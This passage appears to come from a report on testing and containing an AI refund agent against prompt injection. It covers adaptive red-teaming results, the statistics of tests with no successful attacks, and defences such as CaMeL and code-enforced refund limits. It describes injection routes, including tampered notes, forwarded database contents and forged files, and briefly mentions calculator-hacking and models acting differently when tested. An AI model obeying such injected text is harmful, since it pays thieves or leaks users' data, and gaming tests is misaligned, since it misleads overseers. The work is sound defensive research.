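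Such a curve needs a different measure from the usual success rate per attempt. Reflection commissioned Gray Swan to run Shade on Beam, with up to 200 attempts in each scenario. The tests included prompt injections planted in 85 recorded agent sessions. Individual prompt injection attempts rarely worked, but in most scenarios Shade eventually found one that did. Shade is designed to try many unpromising routes, so the success rate per attempt partly measures how widely it explores.

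The contrast with Beam's 3.1% against the fixed message is instructive, but the two tests differed in more than the attacker. Gray Swan used different scenarios and did not run them in Reflection's own agent software, where the protective policy is installed. The Shade results therefore do not show how well that policy would hold up against an attacker who adapts.

The curve is the most useful of these measures to a buyer, but it depends on the attacker as well as the system. Gray Swan trained the prompt injection version of Shade against Claude models, and Reflection warns readers to be careful when comparing Shade's results across models. Another developer's model might look more secure because Shade has had less training against it. If DeepMind had used only its weaker attacking models, the curve for Gemini 4 Argon would have been flat at zero.

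Extending a curve past its last point is also risky. The retailer's attacker may send 1,000 messages, five times Shade's limit, and the competition results show that successes can come faster after thousands of attempts. A flat stretch between attempts 100 and 200 may mean that the remaining scenarios are secure, or that the attacker has run out of ideas for now.

### Commissioning a test of the refund agent

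The retailer's claim is about an attacker who knows the design, so the testers should get the agent's instructions, a description of every filter and the rules for automatic payment. Withholding these to make the test "realistic" mostly wastes paid hours on guessing. The testers can see only as much of the rented model as the supplier's interface exposes, but the thief in the retailer's claim has the same limit.

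The testers need a copy of the whole system, in the recorded version and configuration, with invented customers and payments that move no real money. The retailer should switch off account closures and message limits on this copy, at least at first. Otherwise the testers may spend most of the week opening new accounts instead of attacking the agent.

The test budget is hard to set because the claim's limit of 1,000 messages a month covers only what the attacker sends to the real agent. He knows the design and can rent the same model, so he can build his own copy and practise on it for as long as he likes. A test that gave its attackers 1,000 messages in total would be too easy for the agent to pass.

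One solution is to test in two stages. In the first, each team might have 100 expert hours, $5,000 of computing and unlimited messages to develop attacks on the copy. In the second, each team would get 10 fresh accounts and 1,000 messages, and the retailer would add up the dollars the agent paid out and the records it disclosed. These totals are in the same units as the claim. Each team supplies one observation of what such an attacker takes in a month, however many of the 1,000 messages it sends.

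The choice of testers probably matters more than the number of hours they work. A few participants found the most widely useful attacks in the Gray Swan competition, so two separate teams with track records against strong models are more useful than ten teams without them. A bonus for each new kind of working attack gives testers a reason to continue after they find the first. Automated attackers should run alongside the human testers because they can keep trying for a long time and thieves can use them too.

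The retailer and the testers should agree before the test on when to stop. If the testers stop at their first success and divide one by the number of attempts, they will overstate the success rate on average. When each attempt has a 1% chance of success, this method gives an average estimate of 4.7%. If they stop when the agent's record looks good, they will tend to understate the rate. The simplest rule is to spend the whole budget whatever happens, and to record the time and cost of the first success separately. Nobody should change the agent during the test, and a repaired version needs its own full budget.

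Finally, the contract should require a record of every attempt, including the failures, because readers can't calculate a success rate from the number of successes alone. The rate also depends on which attempts are counted. In the Gray Swan competition, participants asked for a formal verdict on only 67,634 of their 271,588 attempts, usually after they had seen how the agent responded. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of those submitted for a verdict.

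Unreported tests are misleading in the same way as unreported attempts. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, about 13% of tests with 200 attempts will contain no successes. A supplier that ran eight such tests could expect about one with no successes, which it could publish alone. The retailer should therefore ask suppliers for every adaptive test of the current version, including the attackers' access, hours, computing costs and number of attempts.

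The next team can also start from the failed attempts that nearly worked, such as one where the agent prepared a refund and then asked for an order number. Successful attacks need more careful handling because they may also work on other companies' agents. Dziemian and colleagues gave each developer the attacks on its own models, and published only 95 attacks, all of which had failed to transfer to any closed model. The retailer should likewise send its testers' successful attacks to the model's developer and keep them out of the report it circulates to staff.

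## How much a test without successful attacks proves

Suppose the retailer draws 300 attack emails at random from a large collection, sends each one once to a test copy of its refund agent, and the agent issues no refunds. The observed success rate is zero, but an agent that pays out on one attack in 500 would produce the same result more than half the time. The retailer needs to know how high the true rate could be.

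### The upper bound after zero successes

If each attack independently succeeds with probability *p*, all *n* attacks fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The higher *p* is, the less likely a clean result becomes. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

> (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

If none of 300 attacks succeeds, the upper bound on the true success rate is 0.99%, at 95% confidence. The probability that the true rate is below 0.99% also depends on what the retailer had reason to believe before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

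For more than about 30 trials, the bound is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) uses the rule to warn surgeons about reports of perfect safety. In published series of keyhole operations where no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel, the results were still compatible with a risk as high as 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series.

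The attacker in the retailer's claim sends 1,000 messages a month and gains $200 from each success. At a success rate of 0.99%, he would take about $1,990 in an average month, just under the $2,000 limit. But the limit applies to every month. To keep him within it in 95% of months, the rate would have to be about 0.6%, and showing that takes about 500 trials with no successful attack. To keep 95% of months free of disclosures, the rate would have to be 1 in 19,500. Showing that takes about 58,400 such trials and still doesn't establish that disclosure "never" happens.

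An upper bound is also a poor estimate. Suppose a rival product's long record shows an average loss of $1,000 a month. A retailer that compared this with its own agent's upper bound of $1,990 would buy the rival, although its own agent may well lose less. If the retailer had considered every success rate equally likely before the test, its average estimate afterwards would be 1 in 302, or about $660 a month. Another common starting assumption gives half that. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that such conventions can lead to conflicting recommendations and that cautious bounds can lead to worse decisions later. It recommends using whatever the decision-maker knows, since "it is better to be candid than conservative".

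### One message that works half the time

These figures apply only if the thief picks his emails the way the testers did. If he instead finds one message that works half the time and sends it 1,000 times, he collects about $100,000, unless something outside the model, such as a per-account limit, stops the payments.

The test's calculation was correct. If that message, which works half the time, made up one in 10,000 emails in the collection, and nothing else in the collection worked, the average success rate would be 0.005%. A random sample of 300 would then contain no successful attacks 98.5% of the time. But the test measured the average over the collection, and a thief would choose a message that works instead of picking one at random.

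*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) states that a test without successful attacks limits the failure rate only for the distribution of inputs that the test sampled. It sets no limit for any other distribution unless someone can justify an assumption that links the two. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful test requests with 9,089 questions that real people had asked chatbots. By her measure, the test requests were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions.

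Kaur acknowledges that this comparison is weak evidence about attackers, because most of those people were not attacking anything. An attack benchmark could look nothing like ordinary use and still resemble real attacks. Checking whether one does would require a large public collection of real attacks, and she knows of none. She would rather see researchers build one than enlarge the existing benchmarks. It would help the retailer too, though it would consist of attacks on other companies' systems, and a thief who studies the refund agent may write an attack that isn't in it.

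### How far a clean result should shift the odds

A test with no successful attacks can provide a lot of evidence or almost none about the distribution of attacks it sampled, and Kaur's paper shows how to calculate how much. Suppose that either 1% of the attacks work, which is too many for the retailer, or 0.5% do, which is acceptable. The chance of seeing no successful attacks in 300 trials is 4.9% in the first case and 22.2% in the second, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.22. If the retailer thought the two cases equally likely before the test, it should now put the chance of the first at 18%.

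If the rates in question are ten times lower, 0.1% and 0.05%, the same clean result has a 74% chance in one case and an 86% chance in the other. The likelihood ratio is 0.86, and the chance of the bad case falls only from 50% to 46%. In general the ratio is

> Λ = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)]<sup>*n*</sup>

where *p* is the unacceptable rate and *rp* the acceptable one. Kaur sets *r* at 0.5, because a halving of risk is what safety reports most often claim. A ratio of 1 means the test has provided no evidence, and smaller ratios mean stronger evidence of safety.

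Solving for *n* gives the number of clean trials needed to reach a chosen ratio. Kaur's results, for four values of the unacceptable rate, are:

| What the clean result must achieve | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the system is unacceptable | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Give an unacceptable system less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
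| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Each step to the right takes ten times as much work. Kaur assumes that nobody can feasibly run more than 100,000 independent trials. If so, a benchmark with no failures cannot even halve the odds for failures rarer than about 1 in 72,000, though the exact boundary depends on the testing budget. She argues that in such cases people should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on a million variations of school maths problems. When a model made no mistakes, the paper still reported its error rate as a range, from zero to 0.00053%.

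Kaur's main conclusion is that tests can detect common failures but are far too small to detect rare ones. She reviewed eight public test suites with between 250 and 2,100 items. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 100 would have less than a 5% chance of passing seven of the eight. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass even the largest suite 81% of the time. She therefore disagrees with critics who call safety benchmarks worthless, and the arithmetic supports her if the items are independent.

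Comparing two systems takes more trials than setting an upper limit on one system's failure rate. With 400 items each, a test would detect the difference between a 1% and a 0.5% failure rate only about 19% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 3,700 items per system. The retailer's 400 regression cases can therefore show that one model is much worse than another, but they will usually miss a model that fails twice as often.

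Kaur calculates that with 520 prompts and a 1% failure rate, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. But at that rate the single failure also counts in the system's favour, because a bad system would have failed about five times. This makes sense for accidents, but in a security test a thief can resend the one email that worked, so the retailer should investigate it whatever the ratio is. Kaur also notes that a failure testers can reproduce proves the system is capable of it, and no number of clean results can disprove that.

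### The cost of a wrong release

How small the ratio has to be depends on what a mistake would cost. Kaur derives the threshold, τ, from two quantities:

> τ = 1 / (*L* × *O*)

*L* is the loss from releasing an unacceptable system divided by the loss from delaying an acceptable one. *O* is the odds, before the test, that the system is unacceptable. The rule is to release the system if the likelihood ratio is at or below τ, the value at which release and delay have equal expected losses.

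Suppose releasing a bad refund agent would cost the retailer $20,000 before anyone noticed, and delaying a good one would cost $2,000. *L* is then 10. At even odds, τ is 0.1, so the retailer needs 458 clean trials, more than the 300 it has. If earlier evidence had made the agent four times as likely to be acceptable as not, τ would be 0.4 and 182 trials would be enough. At even odds, a regulator who considered a wrong release 100 times as bad as a delay would need 915 trials for a failure rate of 1 in 100 and 92,097 for 1 in 10,000.

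The prior odds strongly affect the result, and a supplier eager to sell will tend to choose favourable ones. It would be sensible to write down both quantities and the ratio *r*, with reasons, before the test starts. If "acceptable" meant a tenth of the bad rate instead of half, the same conclusion would need 255 trials instead of 458.

### Similar prompts count as fewer trials

The formulas require independent trials, but testers often write a few attacks and vary the wording. If the agent resists one version, it will probably resist the next, so the second email adds less information than the first. The usual correction divides the number of trials by the design effect:

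> 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of prompts in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same group. For groups of 10 with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and 300 emails are worth about 158.

Kaur cautions against using 158 in the upper-bound formula because it isn't a real count of trials. She recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate differ from group to group. For 30 groups of 10 with the same correlation, that model gives an upper bound of about 1.4%, or $2,840 a month, so the retailer's clean result no longer supports its $2,000 limit, even as an average.

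This problem is worse for the regression cases, because they combine 40 emails with only 10 attacker goals. If results for the same goal have a correlation of 0.1, the 400 cases provide about as much evidence as 82 independent ones.

Repeated answers to one prompt also form a group. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 report on its Claude 2 model. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and flagged 4 of the prompts, which implies a rate per prompt of between 0.33% and 3.09%. The rate per answer would be closer to what users experience, but it can't be calculated because the report doesn't give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640 sampled.

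### A whole campaign is one trial

If an expert sends 100 emails and uses each reply to write the next, the emails depend on one another, so the whole campaign counts as one trial. Kaur thinks that evaluators who misuse her method to their own advantage are most likely to do it by counting each email as a separate trial. Another independent trial has to start from scratch, with a different expert who has not seen the first one's notes.

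By this measure, adaptive testing seems to prove little unless many teams take part. Suppose the retailer hires two teams and neither takes more than $2,000 from the agent. With *n* = 2, the upper bound is 78%, so most such teams might still be able to beat the agent. The retailer would have to hire 59 teams to lower the bound to 5%.

The likelihood ratio gives a more favorable result, because a good team performs very differently against acceptable and unacceptable agents. Suppose a team has a 90% chance of beating an unacceptable agent and a 10% chance of beating an acceptable one. The team is then one-ninth as likely to fail against an unacceptable agent as against an acceptable one, so a failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.11. A fixed benchmark testing for a 1-in-1,000 failure would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide that much evidence. Two failed campaigns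 lower the ratio to 0.012.

These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements, and how much a failed campaign proves depends on the gap between them. If the team would beat 90% of unacceptable agents and 85% of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns are weaker evidence than one was with the earlier percentages. The retailer could accidentally make the gap this small by counting a campaign as successful whenever the agent paid a single wrong refund, since a skilled team might manage that against almost any agent. Counting a campaign as successful only if it takes more than $2,000 should separate acceptable agents from unacceptable ones much better.

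### Testing the test on a weak system

To measure how often testers can break a weak system, Kaur proposes using a positive control. The testers attack a system known to be weak in the same way as they attack the real one. If they can't break the weak system either, their failure against the real one is little evidence that it is secure. Kaur writes that AI developers routinely build deliberately weakened models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

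The retailer could make a second copy of its agent without the filter or the instructions about suspicious emails, and give both copies to the testers without saying which is which. This also checks the scoring, because if the payment log failed to record wrong refunds, the weakened copy would look secure too, and the retailer would know that something was broken. One success against the weakened copy doesn't establish how often the testers would succeed. Even ten successes in ten independent campaigns show, at 95% confidence, only that they beat such a copy at least 74% of the time.

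The control must not be too weak, because success against easy targets is a poor guide to success against hard ones, as in the Gray Swan competition. A copy with only one protection removed is a better control than an old model with none. If the real agent recognises that it is being tested and behaves more carefully than usual, the control makes the test look more sensitive than it is.

A test also needs a control run without attacks, because a system can fail without being attacked. *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (2026) tested whether hidden instructions could corrupt a model's reading of notices to pilots. Without any attack, the judge marked 6.9% of the answers as unsafe when the model was given one set of instructions and 13.9% when it was given another. The attacks raised the two rates by almost the same amount, 34.9 and 33.6 percentage points. For the refund agent,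 comparing runs with and without attacks would separate thefts from ordinary mistakes.

### What to report about a clean test

Kaur proposes a template for reporting tests in which no attack succeeded. The evaluator states the threat model, what counts as one trial, the exact numbers of trials and successes, the number of answers per prompt, and the correlation within groups. The evaluator also reports the upper bound with and without that correlation, the success rate on the positive control, the threshold τ with the losses and odds behind it, and the strongest claim the result supports. If some failures may be too rare to test, the evaluator has to say so and name the other evidence.

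A short version for the refund agent might read:

The agent paid no wrong refunds when sent 300 attack emails (30 attacks, each worded 10 ways, with one reply per email). At 95% confidence, the upper bound on its rate of wrong refunds is 0.99% if the emails are independent, and 1.4% if results for the same attack have a correlation of 0.1. The same agent without its filter paid 41 wrong refunds on the same emails. The result does not cover attackers who adapt.

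Whoever ran the test already has most of this information and could report it without further testing. Yet in nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator, and no information about correlation.

### The older limit from aircraft software

The same arithmetic applies to aircraft software, for which regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that if an observer with no prior opinion sees a program run for *t* hours without failing, they should give it only a 50:50 chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. To expect even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer must first see a billion such hours or start with a strong and justified belief that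 the program is that reliable.

In the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated how long such a test would last in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If the software had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers running one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

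AI testers have the advantage of speed, because they can run many copies of an agent and don't have to wait for real customers to write. Butler and Finelli calculated that 16 days of testing might be enough for a system that received one input a month, if testers could try an input in a tenth of a second. If each trial of the refund agent cost 10 cents, the 58,400 trials for disclosure would cost less than $6,000. But Littlewood and Strigini also noted that test inputs must represent those the system will meet in use, and faster testing doesn't ensure that. This is harder to achieve for an AI agent than for aircraft software, because attackers change their inputs to defeat the agent.

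Multiplying the failure rates of two separately tested protections gives their combined failure rate only if they fail independently. If a filter misses one attack in 1,000 and the model obeys one in 1,000, one in a million would get through both if they fail independently. Butler and Finelli showed how hard independence is to check. They imagined a system that runs three separately written versions of a program, each failing once in 10,000 hours, and that fails when two of them fail together. Independence predicts about three system failures in 100 million hours. If the true rate were one in 100,000 hours, over 300 times higher, a year of testing would still most likely show none.

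In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder to handle correctly, so a failure in one version makes a failure in another more likely. Attackers look for these harder inputs.

According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear regulators responded with guidelines that did not let engineers assume safety-critical software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was called on to act. Aviation authorities set no numerical target for software errors and relied on good development practice, which Littlewood and Strigini considered insufficient. The international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also states that such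 testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Extrapolating to failures nobody has seen

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for estimating rare failures of language models before they happen. A model's answers to the same request vary, so a request it has refused may still have a one-in-10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer. The method estimates this chance for every request in a test, takes the ten highest values and fits a line that shows how the highest value grows with the number of requests. Extending the line gives a forecast for a much larger number of requests.

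In one study that used 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but a tenfold error could mean losing $20,000 when the forecast was $2,000. The method assumes that later requests come from the same distribution as the test requests and that attackers don't adapt.

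Another approach is to make failures more common and then correct for the increase. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 100 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as a hundredth of a failure. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 for a given request. It depends on the unsafe version failing in the same ways as the original. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), the estimate becomes erratic or collapses if the unsafe version seldom produces some of the failures that matter in the original.

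In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) monitor the original model's answers as it writes them and use more of the sampling budget on partial answers that seem to be heading towards a failure, so they don't need a second model.

Testers can also estimate the chance of a rare failure by breaking it into steps. If one prompt in ten produces a somewhat bad answer, one in ten of those a worse one, and one in ten of those a failure, the overall chance is one in 1,000, and testers can estimate each step from a small sample. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to measure how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, with as few as 200 evaluations and only the model's replies. Its prompts come from an artificial distribution, chosen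 so that the probabilities are known, and the paper states that its results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The method is also harder to apply to refunds, because an agent either pays or doesn't, and it isn't obvious what a "somewhat bad" refusal would be.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used the most realistic inputs. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they took past conversations with one model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted the failures. They set the threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, or one reply in 33,000. Most forecasts of failure rates were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. But a form of cheating called calculator hacking was 21 times as common as predicted, mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the real environment closely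 enough.

The retailer could do something similar by running a new version of its agent on last month's email, though this would measure ordinary mistakes, not resistance to attack.

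## Limiting what a successful attack can do

Testing can't rule out a successful attack on the retailer's refund agent. The retailer can also assume that a thief already controls everything the model writes, and work out how much he could take. Designers who do this rely on containment, which means limits that ordinary software enforces outside the model, so they hold whatever the model produces.

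The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a case for this approach in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, argues that the usual comparison between the two attacks is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a complete fix. Language models don't firmly separate instructions from data, so David C thinks there's a good chance that developers will never fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection.

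The article calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but with a language model they can only make the trick harder and limit the damage. The worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. David C suggests that if the owner can't tolerate the remaining risk, the job may not suit a language model.

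The retailer can apply this by imagining the agent's tools as buttons on its website that any customer may press. A button that shows customers their own orders would be harmless, but one that pays $200 to any card, without limit, could bankrupt the shop in a weekend.

### Fewer permissions, and a planner that never reads the email

The oldest form of containment is least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the permissions its job requires. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) applies this to agents with the rule that an agent may read untrusted input, reach sensitive systems, or change things and send data out, but should never do all three. The refund agent breaks this rule, so the retailer could have it only draft refunds for staff to issue, but that would save much less work.

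Another option is to divide the agent's work between two models, as Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, proposed in 2023. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the text can't directly cause an action.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found a gap in this design. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives an example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model's plan then runs as written, and the document goes to the attacker.

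### How CaMeL works

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues closed this gap in 2025 with a system called CaMeL. Suppose a user asks CaMeL to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

1. The privileged model sees the request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language, which fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
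2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the email in a variable whose contents the privileged model never sees.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns something in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Anything computed from an untrusted value also counts as untrusted, so the address inherits the email's label.
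5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy, such as "send only to trusted recipients". If the address fails the check, the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the resulting security property in two parts. The first is control-flow integrity, which means that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan fixed by the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the plan runs but can't add a branch. The second is that the policies apply to every tool call. If the interpreter works and the policies are right, both parts hold however the attacker words the injection.

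Control-flow integrity and policies stop different attacks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) sorts AgentDojo's 144 banking cases by what the attacker needed. In 97 of them, the attack required an action that the plan for the user's task would never contain, so control-flow integrity was generally enough. In the other 47, the plan already contained what the attacker needed, so only a policy could stop the attack. The same is true of a thief who wants refunds from the refund agent, because every plan includes paying refunds.

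### CaMeL's cost in completed tasks

CaMeL makes an agent less useful even without policies, because the privileged model has to write a program for data it hasn't seen. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this effect without policies, using five models and a set of multi-step professional tasks. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which seem better at planning without seeing the data.

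Policies further reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with its policies on, it blocked every attack but completed 18 of 48 runs, about half as many as with the policies off. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result for an adapted version of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 under the paper's own defence.

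*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that a design with two models fails when the untrusted data specifies the steps. For example, if a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list that arrived by email, the agent can't plan its steps before reading the list.

Most of these drawbacks don't apply to the refund agent because it does the same job for every email. A programmer can write the plan once, so no model has to plan anything. The program identifies the customer, fetches their orders, has a quarantined model pick out the order number and choose a reason from a fixed list, checks the conditions, and then pays or passes the claim to staff. But a thief can still get the quarantined model to report that an intact parcel arrived broken, and so get the program to pay the refund.

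### CaMeL's successors in 2026

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several CaMeL agents work together. In their demonstration, one agent read a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and an orchestrator passed work between them. The database contained a hidden instruction. The first agent and the orchestrator both treated it as data, but the orchestrator then pasted the database's contents into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

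Their fix, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data separately between agents. On a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL individually, and never with multi-CaMeL. The retailer would need a similar separation if its refund agent forwarded difficult claims to a second agent.

Garby and colleagues found leaks within a single agent. CaMeL labels a variable as secret if a secret causes the program to change it, but not if a secret causes the program to leave it alone, so an attacker can sometimes learn the secret from an unchanged variable. Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language without this gap and proved its guarantee in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Roughly, they proved that changing the untrusted data can't change the probabilities of the trusted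 results, except by affecting whether the program finishes.

Their banking agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies off, partly because the agent's programs may explicitly "endorse" untrusted data, and auditors can see when they do. Attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attempts. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. A rule about where data came from can block all payments based on that file or allow them all, but it can't block only the forged one. The refund agent has the same problem with every email it reads.

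Other successors to CaMeL check plans earlier or reduce overhead. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) examines the whole plan before any tool runs, so it can enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before a drastic step. It could check 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies in advance. The other six depend on facts known only once the program runs, such as who can currently open a shared file.

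*CapLite* (2026), a defence for small models, completed as many tasks under attack as CaMeL while using less than a fifth of the tokens, and no attack on it succeeded. Three less restrictive defences in the same comparison completed 6 to 12 percentage points more of the tasks, but let through between 214 and 676 attacks.

*Kairos* (2026) comes closer to avoiding the trade-off between security and usefulness. With one model, it completed 84.6% of harmless tasks, compared with 87.0% for the undefended agent, while CaMeL completed fewer than half in the paper's comparison. Attacks optimised against Kairos still succeeded 8.8% of the time. On open-ended tasks under attack, it completed 37.1%, compared with 55.5% with no defence. *AgentDyn* (2026) found the same weakness more widely on its changing, open-ended tasks, where every defence built around GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks than undefended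 GPT-4o.

### Rules in ordinary code

CaMeL is meant to protect an agent whatever task its user gives it. A company that knows exactly what its agent is for can write narrower rules. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that code can enforce with certainty, called symbolic guardrails. The usual alternative is to have a second model judge whether an action looks safe, but an attacker may be able to fool that model too.

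They began by reviewing 80 benchmarks for the security or safety of agents that use tools, published between January 2022 and March 2026. Of these, 49 gave the agent no security or safety rules. Another 19 gave only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Seven had rules precise enough to check, and the remaining five were unclear. In one benchmark, agents are supposed to refuse to help forge a passport but are never told to put safety before obedience. Another counts a question about a sales lead as a privacy violation in one task and a nearly identical question as legitimate in the next. A good score on most of these benchmarks therefore doesn't show that an agent follows any particular rule.

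Hong and colleagues then examined the rules for three agents with narrow jobs and found that code could enforce 74% of them: 42 of 51 for an airline's customer service agent, 17 of 18 for an in-car voice assistant and 34 of 57 for a medical records assistant. The medical benchmark had no such rules, so the researchers had language models write them. For the airline and car assistants, whose rules came with their benchmarks, the share was 86%.

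Of the 93 enforceable rules, 88 needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. The other five needed data tracking or rules about the order of actions. Code could not enforce requirements about tone, made-up facts or the steps of a conversation. It also could not enforce rules that call for judgement, such as offering compensation only if the customer "explicitly" asks. A developer can sometimes replace such a rule with a cruder one. For example, Hong and colleagues suggest blocking compensation until the customer types the exact word "compensation". Code can check this, but it would frustrate a customer who asks for "money back".

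Finally, they ran each agent twice, first with the rules only in its instructions and then with code enforcing them as well.

| Agent and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without code | Tasks completed, without code | Tasks completed, with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

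With the code in place, no run could break an enforceable rule, because the code rejected every forbidden action. More surprisingly, the agents did not become less useful. The in-car and medical agents improved by more than chance would explain, though the airline agent's gains could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because a blocked agent receives an error message explaining the rule, and can then try something permitted instead of finishing with the wrong result.

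Most of these tasks involved ordinary requests or pushy customers, not skilled attackers. In 50 medical tasks, a simulated user tried to get the agent to break a rule. Without code to enforce the rules, the agent broke one 62% of the time. A skilled attacker would presumably have succeeded more often, but the code would have rejected the same actions.

These results are consistent with CaMeL's losses. CaMeL's policies treat whole categories of data as untrusted, so they forbid many harmless actions along with the harmful ones, whereas a rule against cancelling a flight that has already left forbids almost nothing that an honest customer needs.

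### The refund agent's limits in code

The retailer can write two such rules into its payment software. Each account may receive one automatic refund a month, and the money may go only to the card that paid for the order. The $200 ceiling already applies to each refund, so an attacker with 10 accounts can take at most

> 10 accounts × 1 refund × $200 = $2,000 a month

even if every one of his 1,000 messages fools the model. Without the monthly rule, those messages could bring in $200,000.

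The retailer's clean test of 300 emails also gave a figure just under $2,000, but only as an average for attacks like the ones tested. The payment software receives an account, a card, an amount and a date, but not the email, so the thief gains nothing by rewording his message or practising on a copy of the agent. The limit also holds if the model changes, and it applies every month instead of in 95% of months. The theory of gatekeepers allows this kind of guarantee because software can recognise the forbidden event.

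Engineers can check the limit without first fooling the model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) does this by inserting the attacker's tool call directly, as if the model had already obeyed the attacker. The retailer could write a script that requests a second refund, a refund of $201 and a refund to a different card, and confirm that the software refuses all three.

How the limit is coded matters, though. If "a month" means a calendar month, the thief can collect $2,000 just before midnight on 31 January and another $2,000 just after. A rolling period of 31 days prevents this. If two requests arrive at the same instant, the software might approve both before recording either, so it must check and record each refund in a single step. It must also take the account from the customer's login and not from the model. Otherwise a hijacked model could supply a different account each time, and the retailer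 could lose far more than $2,000, even if the money went to other people's cards.

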